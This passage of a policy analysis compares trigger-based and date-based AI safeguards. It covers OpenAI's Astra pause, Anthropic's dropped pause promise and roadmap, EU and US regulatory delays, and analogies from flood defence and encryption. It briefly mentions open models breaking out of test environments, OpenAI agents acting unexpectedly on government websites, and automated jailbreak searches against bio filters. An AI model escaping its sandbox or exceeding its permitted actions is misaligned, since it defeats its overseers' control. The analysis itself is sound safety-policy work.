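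OpenAI released Astra to selected organisations first and planned to give paying customers and software developers access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It reserved the most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers and planned to extend them gradually to people who defend computer systems. OpenAI warned other users that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

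Restricting functions provides some of the protection of a pause, but OpenAI could still earn money from most of what Astra does. It would continue to withhold the part that attackers would want most. This works only if the company can separate that part from the rest. It is relatively easy to limit a hacking tool to approved users, but harder to separate the biology that helps a drug company from the biology that helps someone make a weapon.

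### Rewriting the framework in the middle of the case

While OpenAI was deciding whether Astra had met the threshold, it was planning to change the framework that contained that threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI wanted a policy that connected its safeguards across training and release and better matched the models it expected to build.

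There are good reasons for such a rewrite. OpenAI had described Critical models before any existed, and had since learned that a model could do damage during a test, before anyone had thought of releasing it. But a company that changes its rules just as they start to constrain it can also make them easier to satisfy. OpenAI seems to have avoided this with Astra. It applied the existing definition, concluded that the model met it, and judged the release by the framework's existing standard, that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. However, that standard leaves OpenAI's leaders a lot of discretion, and they made the final judgment about their own product.

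OpenAI published a further account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November, but does not appear to have published a rewritten framework by early December. So for at least three months, outsiders knew the policy would change but not how. It is also unclear who was preparing the change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks, which the company disputes. But several senior safety staff had left, including the head of safety systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

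### What a pause can and cannot supply

In the fast case of the worked example, a four-month pause makes up for the late trigger. A pause can mean delaying a release, which keeps a finished model away from malicious users, or stopping training, which prevents a more dangerous model from existing and so also protects against theft and accidents. OpenAI did some of each, but the release delay mattered more for preventing misuse.

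Both measures become more expensive the longer they last, because competitors keep improving. Suppose that hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, and that a company stops completely while an equally capable rival carries on:

| Length of pause | Rival's lead at the end |
|---|---|
| 27 days | 1.14 times as capable |
| 6 months | 2.4 times as capable |
| 12 months | 5.9 times as capable |

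OpenAI stopped only some of its work, so it would have lost less than the first row implies. A leading company can survive a disadvantage of that size, but it might not survive the one in the last row, which is for a 12-month pause, the time needed to build the safeguard in the worked example. A developer can therefore use a pause to finish a safeguard that is nearly ready, but will be very reluctant to use one to build a safeguard from scratch.

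The problem is worse when nobody knows how to build the safeguard, because a developer that has promised to wait for it must pause indefinitely or break its promise.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic addressed this situation in September 2023, before any of its models forced it to. When it introduced its policy, it explained that the rules implicitly required it to stop training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety measures. Many readers considered this the most important part of the policy because it set a consequence for failing to provide the safeguards that the if-then commitment required.

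The May 2025 version allowed Anthropic an exception to this promise. It could lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the danger. If it used the exception, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

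In February 2026 Anthropic removed the general promise. The new policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it puts many of the strictest safeguards in the second group. Anthropic still said it would delay development, but only if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) later said the company had "dialed back that language".

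Karnofsky defended the decision with three main arguments. First, competitors would carry on during a pause, so Anthropic would lose influence and the public would gain little safety. Second, ambiguous test results would probably not persuade anyone else to stop. Third, the highest security standard was out of reach, so a promise to pause until Anthropic met it was close to a promise to stop permanently. A RAND study had concluded that no company could yet protect a model's weights against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

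Critics said the company had broken a promise that the public and its own staff had relied on. In their view, a commitment to pause is only worth something if it holds when pausing would hurt the company. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME he worried that without a clear threshold that halts development, danger could rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

The exception strengthens the critics' case. It already allowed Anthropic to continue if a reckless competitor made its restraint pointless, provided it said so publicly. By removing the whole promise, the company also freed itself to continue when no competitor had yet passed the threshold. Karnofsky's argument about security is harder to answer, because the exception did not cover a standard that nobody could meet, and it is better for a company that expects to break a promise to withdraw it openly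 than to reinterpret it under pressure.

Anthropic could have kept a narrower promise, though, to delay a release until its filters worked, since it knew how to build and run them. The arguments for dropping the promise apply mainly to safeguards that would take an unknown or very long time to build. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that a company can keep a promise to wait a few weeks.

### Karnofsky's prediction and the Astra case

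Karnofsky also predicted that no company would pause significantly on its own. Six months later, OpenAI appeared to be doing so, with no agreement with its rivals to stop together. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, thought this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed down because of what its own AI could do. According to Axios, Anthropic had said days before the 18 August statement that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

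Whether the prediction failed depends on what counts as significant. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, delayed its largest run until 28 August and continued smaller runs under stricter rules. Axios observed at the time that neither company was stopping. OpenAI's delays were far shorter than the months or years that the older promises might have required.

OpenAI's reasons for pausing also make the pause harder to use as a test of Karnofsky's prediction, which was mainly about pauses that are not in a company's own interest. This pause was partly in OpenAI's interest because it could calm regulators and keep valuable staff. OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing breach, and lawmakers were watching. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that even more of its researchers would have left without a pause.

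OpenAI stopped a second time in late September. Condon reports that it halted training of its latest models after its agents behaved unexpectedly on US government websites, and said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. The company expected to "hit pause" again. AISI had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by early December, so the halt could have delayed the next version by at most about ten weeks.

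The prediction was therefore too pessimistic about short pauses. A leading company has now stopped some of its training twice within three months and accepted the delay. The prediction has held so far for long pauses, which are the ones that could make up for a badly mistimed trigger. Both training halts followed incidents, and the only precedent for a company stopping before anything goes wrong is the weeks after 7 August.

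Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause. Axios reports that she sees slowing down as a way to give developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not as a fixed delay. OpenAI restarted its large run once the new requirements were in place. A fixed pause might have ended before the work was done, or left researchers idle after they had finished. The weakness of an open-ended pause is that the company itself decides when it has met the standard, and the longer it waits, the more incentive it has to decide that it has.

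### Why one company's pause doesn't protect everyone else

A pause by one developer protects society only until somebody else offers the same capability without adequate safeguards. If the nearest careless competitor is one month behind, a 12-month pause protects society for one month. The protection lasts longer if competitors are careful too, because users then face filters whichever developer's model they use.

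Leading companies can be only a few weeks apart, as with Mythos and GPT-5.5. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma, in which companies increasingly agree that they may need to slow down, but none can risk doing so alone. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging the US government to support an international system for slowing development.

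OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared standards. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed such standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities and would have to put safeguards in place before each step up.

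This amounts to an if-then commitment for the whole industry. It would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of pausing, because rivals would have to stop at the same threshold. But the proposal does not yet define the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need to go past it, and the political conditions are poor. In September President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon. An agreement among American companies would also leave out developers in other countries, including those that publish their models' weights.

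### The diffusion lag

Once anyone can download a model with a dangerous capability, neither a pause nor a filter at the leading companies can prevent its misuse. OpenAI has acknowledged that such capabilities "will not remain confined to a few frontier laboratories". The time a developer can gain by holding its own model back is therefore limited by the diffusion lag, which is how long the capability takes to spread to models anyone can download.

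Estimates of the lag vary, and the most widely cited ones measure general ability. The research group Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Two months later, AISI put the gap at four to eight months. Both figures are about a year old and predate Mythos and Astra. The lag for one dangerous skill could be longer if the skill depends on training that open developers can't afford, or shorter if they concentrate on it. By August 2026, open models had also broken out of test environments, as Constantin notes, so at least some of the relevant skills had already spread.

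The diffusion lag also depends on how fast AI is improving. If open developers stay a fixed number of doublings behind, they are fewer months behind when each doubling takes less time. The faster progress that makes a trigger late would therefore also shorten the lag.

In an April 2025 essay, Toner argued that trying to keep dangerous AI capabilities from spreading would fail in the long run, because the cost of reproducing a capability falls quickly after someone first achieves it. Toner proposed that governments and companies instead treat the period before a capability becomes widely available as an "adaptation buffer", during which society prepares. Unlike the buffer between an alert level and a danger level, this one is a length of time and begins when the capability first appears. Society could use it to improve DNA screening and outbreak detection, and defenders against hacking could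 use it to repair software.

### The restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic put this idea into practice in April 2026. It withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to large technology companies and about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. It called this work Project Glasswing and set aside up to $100 million in free use of the model for it.

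The scheme gave defenders an advantage, but its size depended on how quickly they could make repairs. When Anthropic announced Mythos, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Mythos sped up finding flaws far more than installing repairs. A model can find a flaw in hours, but programmers then have to write and test a repair, and the owners of millions of machines have to install it.

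The head start over other companies was also short. GPT-5.5 soon showed similar skill, and by September OpenAI had released Astra. Neither release ended the adaptation buffer completely, because attackers who used those models still had to get past refusals, filters and account checks. The buffer ends when someone publishes the weights of a comparable model, because attackers can then use that model without restrictions against any unpatched machine.

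OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the current period a "defender's window", in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may be temporary. It recommends giving defenders advanced AI and fixing problems that have persisted for decades, such as weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. Defenders could get the AI within months, but the older problems almost certainly could not be fixed that quickly, because most organisations that have neglected maintenance for decades won't catch up on a few months' notice.

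Restricting access also means choosing how many users to admit. A short list of trusted users leaves out small hospitals and local governments, which are among the easiest targets, but a longer list makes it more likely that someone steals or misuses an account. Anthropic responded by concentrating on the makers of widely used software, whose fixes can protect organisations that never receive the model.

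### When the diffusion lag rescues a late trigger

The diffusion lag helps only with safeguards outside the model, such as software repairs and DNA screening. A developer's own filters have to work on the day it releases the model. If they aren't ready by then, only delaying or restricting the release will help.

For an outside safeguard, the condition for a trigger to be early enough becomes:

warning time + diffusion lag ≥ detection lag + build time

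This assumes that every developer with the capability successfully restricts it until open models catch up. The next table applies the condition to three cases from the worked example where the safeguard was late, using the low and high ends of the 2025 estimates.

| Case | Late without the lag | With a 3-month lag | With an 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger, doubling time of 4 months | 4 months | 1 month late | 4 months early |
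| Trigger, jump of two doublings at a doubling time of 8 months | 8 months | 5 months late | On time |
| Calendar that assumed 8-month doublings when they took 4 | 16 months | 13 months late | 8 months late |

A lag of this size can make up for a moderately late trigger, but not for a calendar based on a badly wrong growth forecast. The eight-month column is also optimistic for the first and third rows, because the diffusion lag is likely to be short when capability doubles every 4 months.

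If a trigger fires only at the danger level, there is no warning time, and the entire response has to fit within the diffusion lag of three to eight months. That may be enough for a software company to repair its main products, but it is far too short for the safeguard in the worked example, where detecting the need and building the safeguard take 16 months. A law that takes 24 months from the same starting point would arrive 16 to 21 months after open models reached the danger level.

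The lag starts when a capability first appears, which may be inside a company that has told nobody, but defenders can use that time only after they learn about the capability. OpenAI announced its concern about Astra 27 days before the release. If it had kept quiet until launch, and open models were three months behind, defenders would have lost almost a third of their available time.

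## Are safeguards with fixed dates delivered on time?

A fixed date can spare a developer the rush that OpenAI faced with Astra, but a dated safeguard can fail in three ways. It can be late, it can be on time but too weak, or it can be on time but arrive after the threat. The third failure is easy to overlook because the planners have done everything they promised.

### Anthropic's roadmap so far

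Anthropic set the first goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap in February 2026, the month it dropped its general promise to pause. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) is a public archive of the goals it has closed. Together with the current roadmap, it gives this record up to the last update, on 19 October:

| Goal | Original due date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
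| Choose and start ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Logged as done on 2 April |
| First phase of a test environment with extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then largely met |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Logged as done on 8 July |
| Prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Checks on whether models follow Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's statement of how they should behave | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
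| Policy proposal on outside evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Open |
| Automated search for jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |
| Automated investigation of cyber attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Central records of AI development, with AI checking them for threats | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Policy proposals on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Open |
| Broad security upgrade | 1 July 2027 | Open, and widened in October |

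Six of these goals have come due. Anthropic met four of them on time or within about a week, postponed one by four and a half months before largely meeting it, and retired one with some of the work undone.

The automated search for jailbreaks is the most impressive result. Anthropic set out to build an internal method at least as good as all the outsiders it pays to find jailbreaks combined, with only moderate confidence that it would succeed. It met the goal 87 days early. It compared the finished system with outsiders' submissions from April to September, using eight questions and three generations of its biological-weapons filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and filter, and tied it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the outsiders had weeks or months.

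However, the published comparison covers only filters for biological weapons, while the goal also included filters for chemical weapons. Anthropic also assessed its own work. Finding a weakness in a filter protects nobody until engineers fix it, although a company that can search this quickly is more likely to find weaknesses before attackers do.

The retired goal concerned the models' own behaviour more than misuse, but it is the closest example in the record to a missed date. Anthropic had promised to check a sample of its training data for conflicts with the Constitution. It ran the check, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. It had also promised to test its safety arguments thoroughly, but admitted testing them less extensively than it had intended. Anthropic explained why it stopped the routine data check, but not why the testing fell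 short.

Most of the goals that have come due were for documents, decisions or prototypes. The main exception is the output-checking project, which led Anthropic to add digital signatures to all its internal model traffic. The large working safeguards are due in 2027. The record is therefore better evidence that Anthropic finishes studies on time than that it finishes safeguards on time.

A study with a fixed date can still change a company's plans. When Anthropic postponed the secure test environment in May, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, after building prototypes, Anthropic planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had done little work on physical security, which was part of the original idea.

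The attack-investigation goal will come too late for the first threats even if Anthropic meets it. Anthropic had already seen coordinated attempts to use its models for espionage when it set the goal. It can investigate such attempts with more human effort in the meantime, so meeting the goal should improve its existing protection on 1 January 2027.

### Targets that are ambitious but achievable

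Karnofsky, who led the work on the February policy, argues that a public target motivates work best when it is ambitious but achievable. He compares this to a runner, who gets a better time by chasing a personal best than by chasing the world record. Under the old policy, Anthropic based its targets on what would keep the risk low, whether or not anyone knew how to meet them. For the roadmap, staff asked who would have to do the work, whether those people thought it was possible, and whether the company might later wish it had spent the effort on something else.

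Karnofsky's evidence comes from the ASL-3 protections. To make the filters hold up against jailbreaks, Anthropic needed engineers to build them into its products, other staff to handle complaints and requests for exemptions, and partner companies to run the same filters on their own platforms. Many of these people had other priorities. In Karnofsky's account, they cooperated because everyone knew the company's leaders had publicly committed to the goal, so anyone who put that goal at risk met resistance.

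The security target worked less well because staff disagreed about what it meant. Some thought that even a technically skilled employee with authorised access should be unable to steal a model, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others had a lower standard, which he thinks the company probably met without its main new control, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. He also worries that the focus on a few prominent measures drew effort away from routine security work.

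This testimony is useful evidence about goals but weak evidence about dates, because Anthropic built the filters under a trigger-based policy with no fixed due date. Their success supports setting near, concrete targets, whether those are tied to triggers or to dates. The roadmap also has a weaker penalty for failure. Under the old policy, a team that failed might have forced the company to stop training new models. Under the roadmap, a failure will annoy the team's managers and embarrass the company. Karnofsky expects the more realistic goals to make up for this, but admits that he can't be confident.

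The main objection is that a company that picks goals it can achieve will meet most of them, whether or not they are enough to protect its models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi) complains that the roadmap contains "public goals" rather than commitments, and that the new policy leaves almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. If protecting a model from the strongest state hackers takes ten measures and a company can manage four this year, it can list those four, deliver each on time and still leave the model exposed.

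Karnofsky would not dispute the arithmetic. He wanted to separate the roadmap, which lists what the company can do, from its risk reports, which assess how much danger remains. Even if the company met every date on the roadmap, he and the critics would still disagree about what should happen when a risk report shows that the achievable measures are not enough. Critics want a rule that stops the company, while Karnofsky wants it to be free to decide.

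### The Seoul deadline

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Four more joined later. Each company was to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk that low.

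Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks before making the promise. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, which suggests they finished because of the deadline. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released only a draft, which applied to unspecified future models, on the day the Paris summit opened. It promised a revised version within three months but took more than six. METR counted 12 published policies in March 2025, so eight of the 20 signatories, including the French company Mistral AI, were late.

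Most of the 12 documents described dangerous capabilities, tests for them and protections for the model's weights, and many gave conditions for stopping work. But Stelling and colleagues later gave these same policies low scores. Eight companies missed the Seoul deadline, and many of the others met it with a weak document.

A company could meet the deadline with a weak document because nobody had set a test for an adequate one. Anthropic had set a test for its jailbreak goal in advance, requiring the system to match or beat the company's paid outsiders. Seoul's organisers could similarly have listed minimum contents, though fewer companies might then have signed.

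### The EU's timetable for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and gave providers of most high-risk systems until 2 August 2026 to comply. Providers of systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, had a year longer. Companies were meant to have technical standards to work from by then, but these were late.

The European Commission proposed starting the rules for high-risk AI systems once companies had adequate support, with backstop dates as the latest possible start. Legislators kept only the backstop dates. This delayed the rules for most high-risk systems by 16 months, the longest delay the proposal allowed according to Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), and those for regulated products by 12 months. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that publishing the standards would not have been enough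 to start the rules sooner under the proposal, because the Commission also had to decide that the support was adequate. Most of the rules would have started six months after that decision, so they could have started before December 2027 only if the Commission had decided before June 2027.

In the preamble to the new law, the European Union attributes the postponement to late standards, late guidance and delays in setting up national authorities. It asks the Commission to have the supporting measures ready "in due time", but the passage sets no date for the standards.

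According to Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026), negotiators agreed on the postponement on 7 May 2026 and the Council adopted it on 29 June, only 34 days before the old deadline. Companies that had waited to prepare therefore had an advantage over those that had already spent money to comply on time. Some companies will probably count on another postponement before December 2027.

The delay also widens an exemption. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the rules apply, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change. Companies now have another 12 to 16 months to bring systems to market under this exemption.

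A rule more directly concerned with misuse was delayed less than the high-risk rules. It requires providers of generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, but providers with systems already on the market had until 2 December. Even the original date was two and a half years after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. EU law would not have covered those calls, but they show that people were using such fakes long before the rule applied.

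### US screening of DNA orders

Screening synthetic DNA orders works no matter which AI model someone uses, because anyone with dangerous instructions still needs the DNA. The US government first issued voluntary guidance in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). President Biden's 2023 order on AI made screening a condition of federal research funding. In April 2024, the White House OSTP set out the details in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) and presented them as a way to manage the risks of AI.

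Under that framework, federally funded researchers could buy synthetic DNA, and desktop machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the screening rules. The requirement was due to start on 26 April 2025. A wider definition of dangerous sequences was to follow on 13 October 2026, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's guide.

On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first date, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline, according to the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes support from both parties and from companies that wanted binding rules, so industry resistance does not explain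 the delay well. In June 2026 researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (GEN, 2026).

The new policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. It will therefore be fully in force in October 2027, about two and a half years after the original start date.

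The replacement is stronger than the framework in several ways:

- Under the framework, suppliers mostly vouched for themselves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, will now verify the screening systems and test them with simulated attacks.
- Desktop machines must refuse any job that a verified system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.
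- An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for up to five years.

The policy also has serious gaps. It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Kevin Esvelt, a biosecurity researcher at MIT, told *Science* that exempting orders shorter than 50 bases leaves a loophole. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy doesn't cover the many desktop machines already in use. NIST also may not receive the funding its work depends on. NTI wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier and give the Commerce Department one year to write the rules. Even if Congress passes such a law early in 2027, the rules may not exist until 2028.

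The date for DNA screening slipped, and the new safeguard still leaves out customers whom an attacker could easily imitate. The original requirement was due in April 2025, the same month that o3 matched expert virologists on a written test. By that measure of how the threat was growing, the first date was about right.

The biology panel's estimates give a rough idea of how much risk the delay might add. If mandatory screening and protected AI models cut the yearly risk of a major epidemic from 1.5% to 0.4%, a delay of two and a half years adds nearly 3 percentage points to the total risk. This is an upper limit, because companies already had some filters and neither version of the policy covered all orders.

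The government got a better safeguard by taking longer. But it could have left the 2024 requirement in force while it wrote the new one, so that researchers had some screening rules to follow.

### What a delay costs

A delay does more harm when capability grows faster. The table converts three of these slips into doublings, using the two faster growth rates from the worked example:

| Delay | Length | Doublings if each takes 8 months | Doublings if each takes 4 months |
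|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's secure test environment | 4.5 months | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Replacement DNA policy, past its 2025 deadline | 15 months | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| AI Act rules for most high-risk systems | 16 months | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The danger level in the worked example is four doublings away, and two or all four of those doublings would happen during a delay as long as the AI Act's.

Overruns can make safeguards late under either a calendar or a trigger. The AI Act's timetable grew from 24 months to 40, an overrun of two-thirds. With the same overrun, the 12-month build in the worked example would take 20 months. Under a calendar, the safeguard would then arrive 8 months late even if the growth forecast had been exactly right. Under the trigger, it would arrive just in time with 8-month doublings and 12 months late with 4-month doublings. Planners should therefore add a realistic overrun to their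 build time, and two-thirds is not an extreme assumption for work that depends on legislation or standards bodies.

A larger margin does not help when a government withdraws a safeguard that is already due, as the United States did in May 2025. Lawmakers can guard against this by requiring the old safeguard to stay in force until its replacement is working.

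## How have other fields chosen between triggers and dates?

People in other fields have also had to schedule slow or costly measures without knowing how fast conditions would change. London's flood planners base their dates on measured sea levels and revise the dates every few years. The US government set fixed dates for replacing encryption that future computers could break. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, replaced a date with an unemployment threshold and abandoned the threshold 15 months later.

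### London's flood defences

The Thames Barrier is a row of steel gates that closes to keep storm tides out of central London. Together with 330 kilometres of walls and embankments, it protects about 1.4 million people. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published Thames Estuary 2100, a plan for upgrading these defences over the rest of the century. The planners could not reliably forecast how much extreme water levels would rise by 2100. Their central case was 90 centimetres, but their worst case was at first 4.2 metres, which they later cut to 2.7. Building for the worst case straight away could have wasted billions of pounds, but London could have been left exposed to flooding if they had planned only for the central case.

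Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008), in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, describe how the planners dealt with this. They choose indicators, such as mean sea level and the number of times the Barrier closes each year. For each one, they find the threshold at which the existing defences will no longer be good enough, decide what to build, and estimate the lead time for planning and construction. They then measure how fast the indicator is changing, estimate when it will reach the threshold, and work backwards:

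decision date = expected date of reaching the threshold − lead time − allowance for uncertainty

The threshold corresponds to the danger level in an AI schedule, and the lead time to the build time. The alert level depends on how fast the sea is rising. Suppose the walls will be too low once the sea is 50 centimetres higher, and raising them takes 30 years. If the sea rises by 3.6 millimetres a year, it will rise about 11 centimetres during the work, so planners have to decide by the time it has risen 39 centimetres. At 10 millimetres a year, they have to decide by 20 centimetres. Unlike a fixed buffer, the gap between the alert level and the threshold widens when growth is faster, provided that planners notice the change in time.

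Marjolijn Haasnoot and three co-authors set out a general method of this kind in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). Planners form a long-term vision, commit only to short-term actions, and agree on a framework for later decisions. In *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019) explain that any measure may reach an "adaptation tipping point", where changing conditions stop it from meeting its objectives. Planners draw the possible sequences of measures like a metro map and choose signals for when to switch lines. On the Thames, the lines don't separate until the sea has risen by more than 50 centimetres, so people who disagree about the worst case can still agree on the next steps.

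The Environment Agency checks its indicators every five years and revises the whole plan every ten. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists what changed in the first full revision:

| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the Barrier | By 2040 | By 2040 |
| Time needed to plan that work | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
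| Raise defences upstream of the Barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Decide how to upgrade or replace the Barrier | By 2050 | By 2040 |
| Have the upgraded or new barrier working | By 2070 | By 2070 |

The upstream date moved because operators have to close the Barrier more often as the sea rises. Above an average of about 50 closures a year, they would not have enough time for maintenance. Higher walls upstream would let them leave the gates open for more of the ordinary high tides.

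The number of Thames Barrier closures would make a poor trigger by itself. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) records 50 closures in 2013–14, but more than 10 in only two other years up to 2020, and no statistically significant upward trend. A trigger based on a single year would have fired in 2014, while one that required a clear trend would not have fired by 2021. The agency relies on a model instead. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes simulations that combine sea-level rise with tidal cycles, storm surges and possible changes in river flow. The results led the agency to bring the upstream deadline forward by 15 years, partly because peaks in the tidal cycle would increase closures sooner.

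The other changes had little to do with the sea. The agency had underestimated in its first plan how long people take to act. It still expects to need the upgraded or new barrier in 2070, but it now wants a decision ten years earlier, to leave enough time for planning and approval. It also has to start planning the downstream walls five to ten years sooner for the same deadline. It cannot simply order the work, because other organisations and landowners maintain 88% of the estuary's fixed defences.

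Even the revised dates may be too late. In August 2026, senior agency officials told the Financial Times that London might need a new barrier between 2050 and 2060 because heavier use was wearing out the gates faster than expected (Rosanes, *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*). Construction could take up to 30 years. On those figures, the latest safe date for a decision was between 2020 and 2030, and a decision in 2040 could produce a barrier 10 to 20 years late. This was the officials' view rather than a formal revision, but it shows the danger of monitoring the threat more closely than the condition of the safeguard.

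The planners limited the damage from such errors by making their plans easier to change. Ramsbottom and Reeder recommended building foundations that can carry higher walls later and doing some design work early to shorten the lead time. According to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, officials also intend to secure land for every possible scheme until they choose one. These steps cost far less than a barrier, and most are useful however fast the sea rises.

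### Replacing vulnerable encryption

Much of the encryption that protects internet traffic and government messages relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a useful amount of time, but a large enough quantum computer could. NIST, the US standards body, published the first standards for replacement methods in August 2024, but organisations need years to find and replace the old encryption in all their systems.

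The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the timing problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years that migration to new encryption takes, and z the number of years until somebody has a capable quantum computer. Migration is already late if

x + y > z

People keep sending data under the old encryption until the migration ends in year y. The last of that data has to stay secret until year x + y. If the machine exists before then, its owner can read that data.

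Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 20 years, migration takes 10 years, and the machine is 15 years away. The secrecy and migration periods add up to 30 years, twice the time available, so the hospital needed to start migrating 15 years ago and finish five years ago. For data that must stay secret for only two years, the total is 12 years, and the hospital can wait three years before starting.

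A trigger that fires when the machine appears would not protect the hospital's records. An intelligence agency that built the machine would have strong reasons to hide it, so others might not know that the trigger should fire. Even a public announcement would come too late, because spies can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once they have the machine, and new encryption cannot protect messages they have already copied.

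Planners could instead watch for an earlier sign, such as the number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, in the largest known machine. But the number needed to break encryption can fall as methods improve. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA-2048, a common type of encryption, would take 20 million qubits. In May 2025 Gidney published a method that needed fewer than one million. If planners had set a trigger at 5 million qubits in 2019, they would have expected machines to double in size twice more before they could break RSA-2048. After the 2025 paper, the trigger would have been more than five times the number needed.

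The US government chose dates. A presidential memorandum set 2035 as the target for federal systems, according to Mondaq, and NIST drafted a timetable in November 2024. The draft would deprecate the vulnerable methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035 (Regenscheid, 2026). The 2030 step applies to weaker keys such as RSA-2048. According to Encryption Consulting, a security firm, deprecated methods are discouraged but still allowed with restrictions, while systems following NIST's standards may no longer use disallowed methods at all.

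Gidney's lower estimate did not change the 2035 date. Encryption Consulting reports that a later memorandum from the White House budget office, M-26-15, also sets 2035 for full migration. In August 2026, NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page still listed the timetable as a draft, 21 months after its release. The date was supposed to reflect a forecast, and the evidence behind that forecast has changed, although a steady date is easier to plan around.

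One date also can't suit all data. A message sent in late 2035 that must stay secret for ten years is safe only if nobody has a quantum computer that can break its encryption before late 2045. NIST expects organisations with sensitive, long-lived data to move sooner. Digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message or a piece of software, are usually less urgent because nobody can forge them this way until such a computer exists, but NIST proposed the same dates for signatures as for secrecy.

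Dates were still the right choice for protecting secrecy, because no trigger could have started the work in time. They are also practical here because engineers know what to install. The risk is that organisations will treat 2035 as the date to start work, although under Mosca's inequality they may already need to have finished.

### The Federal Reserve's unemployment threshold

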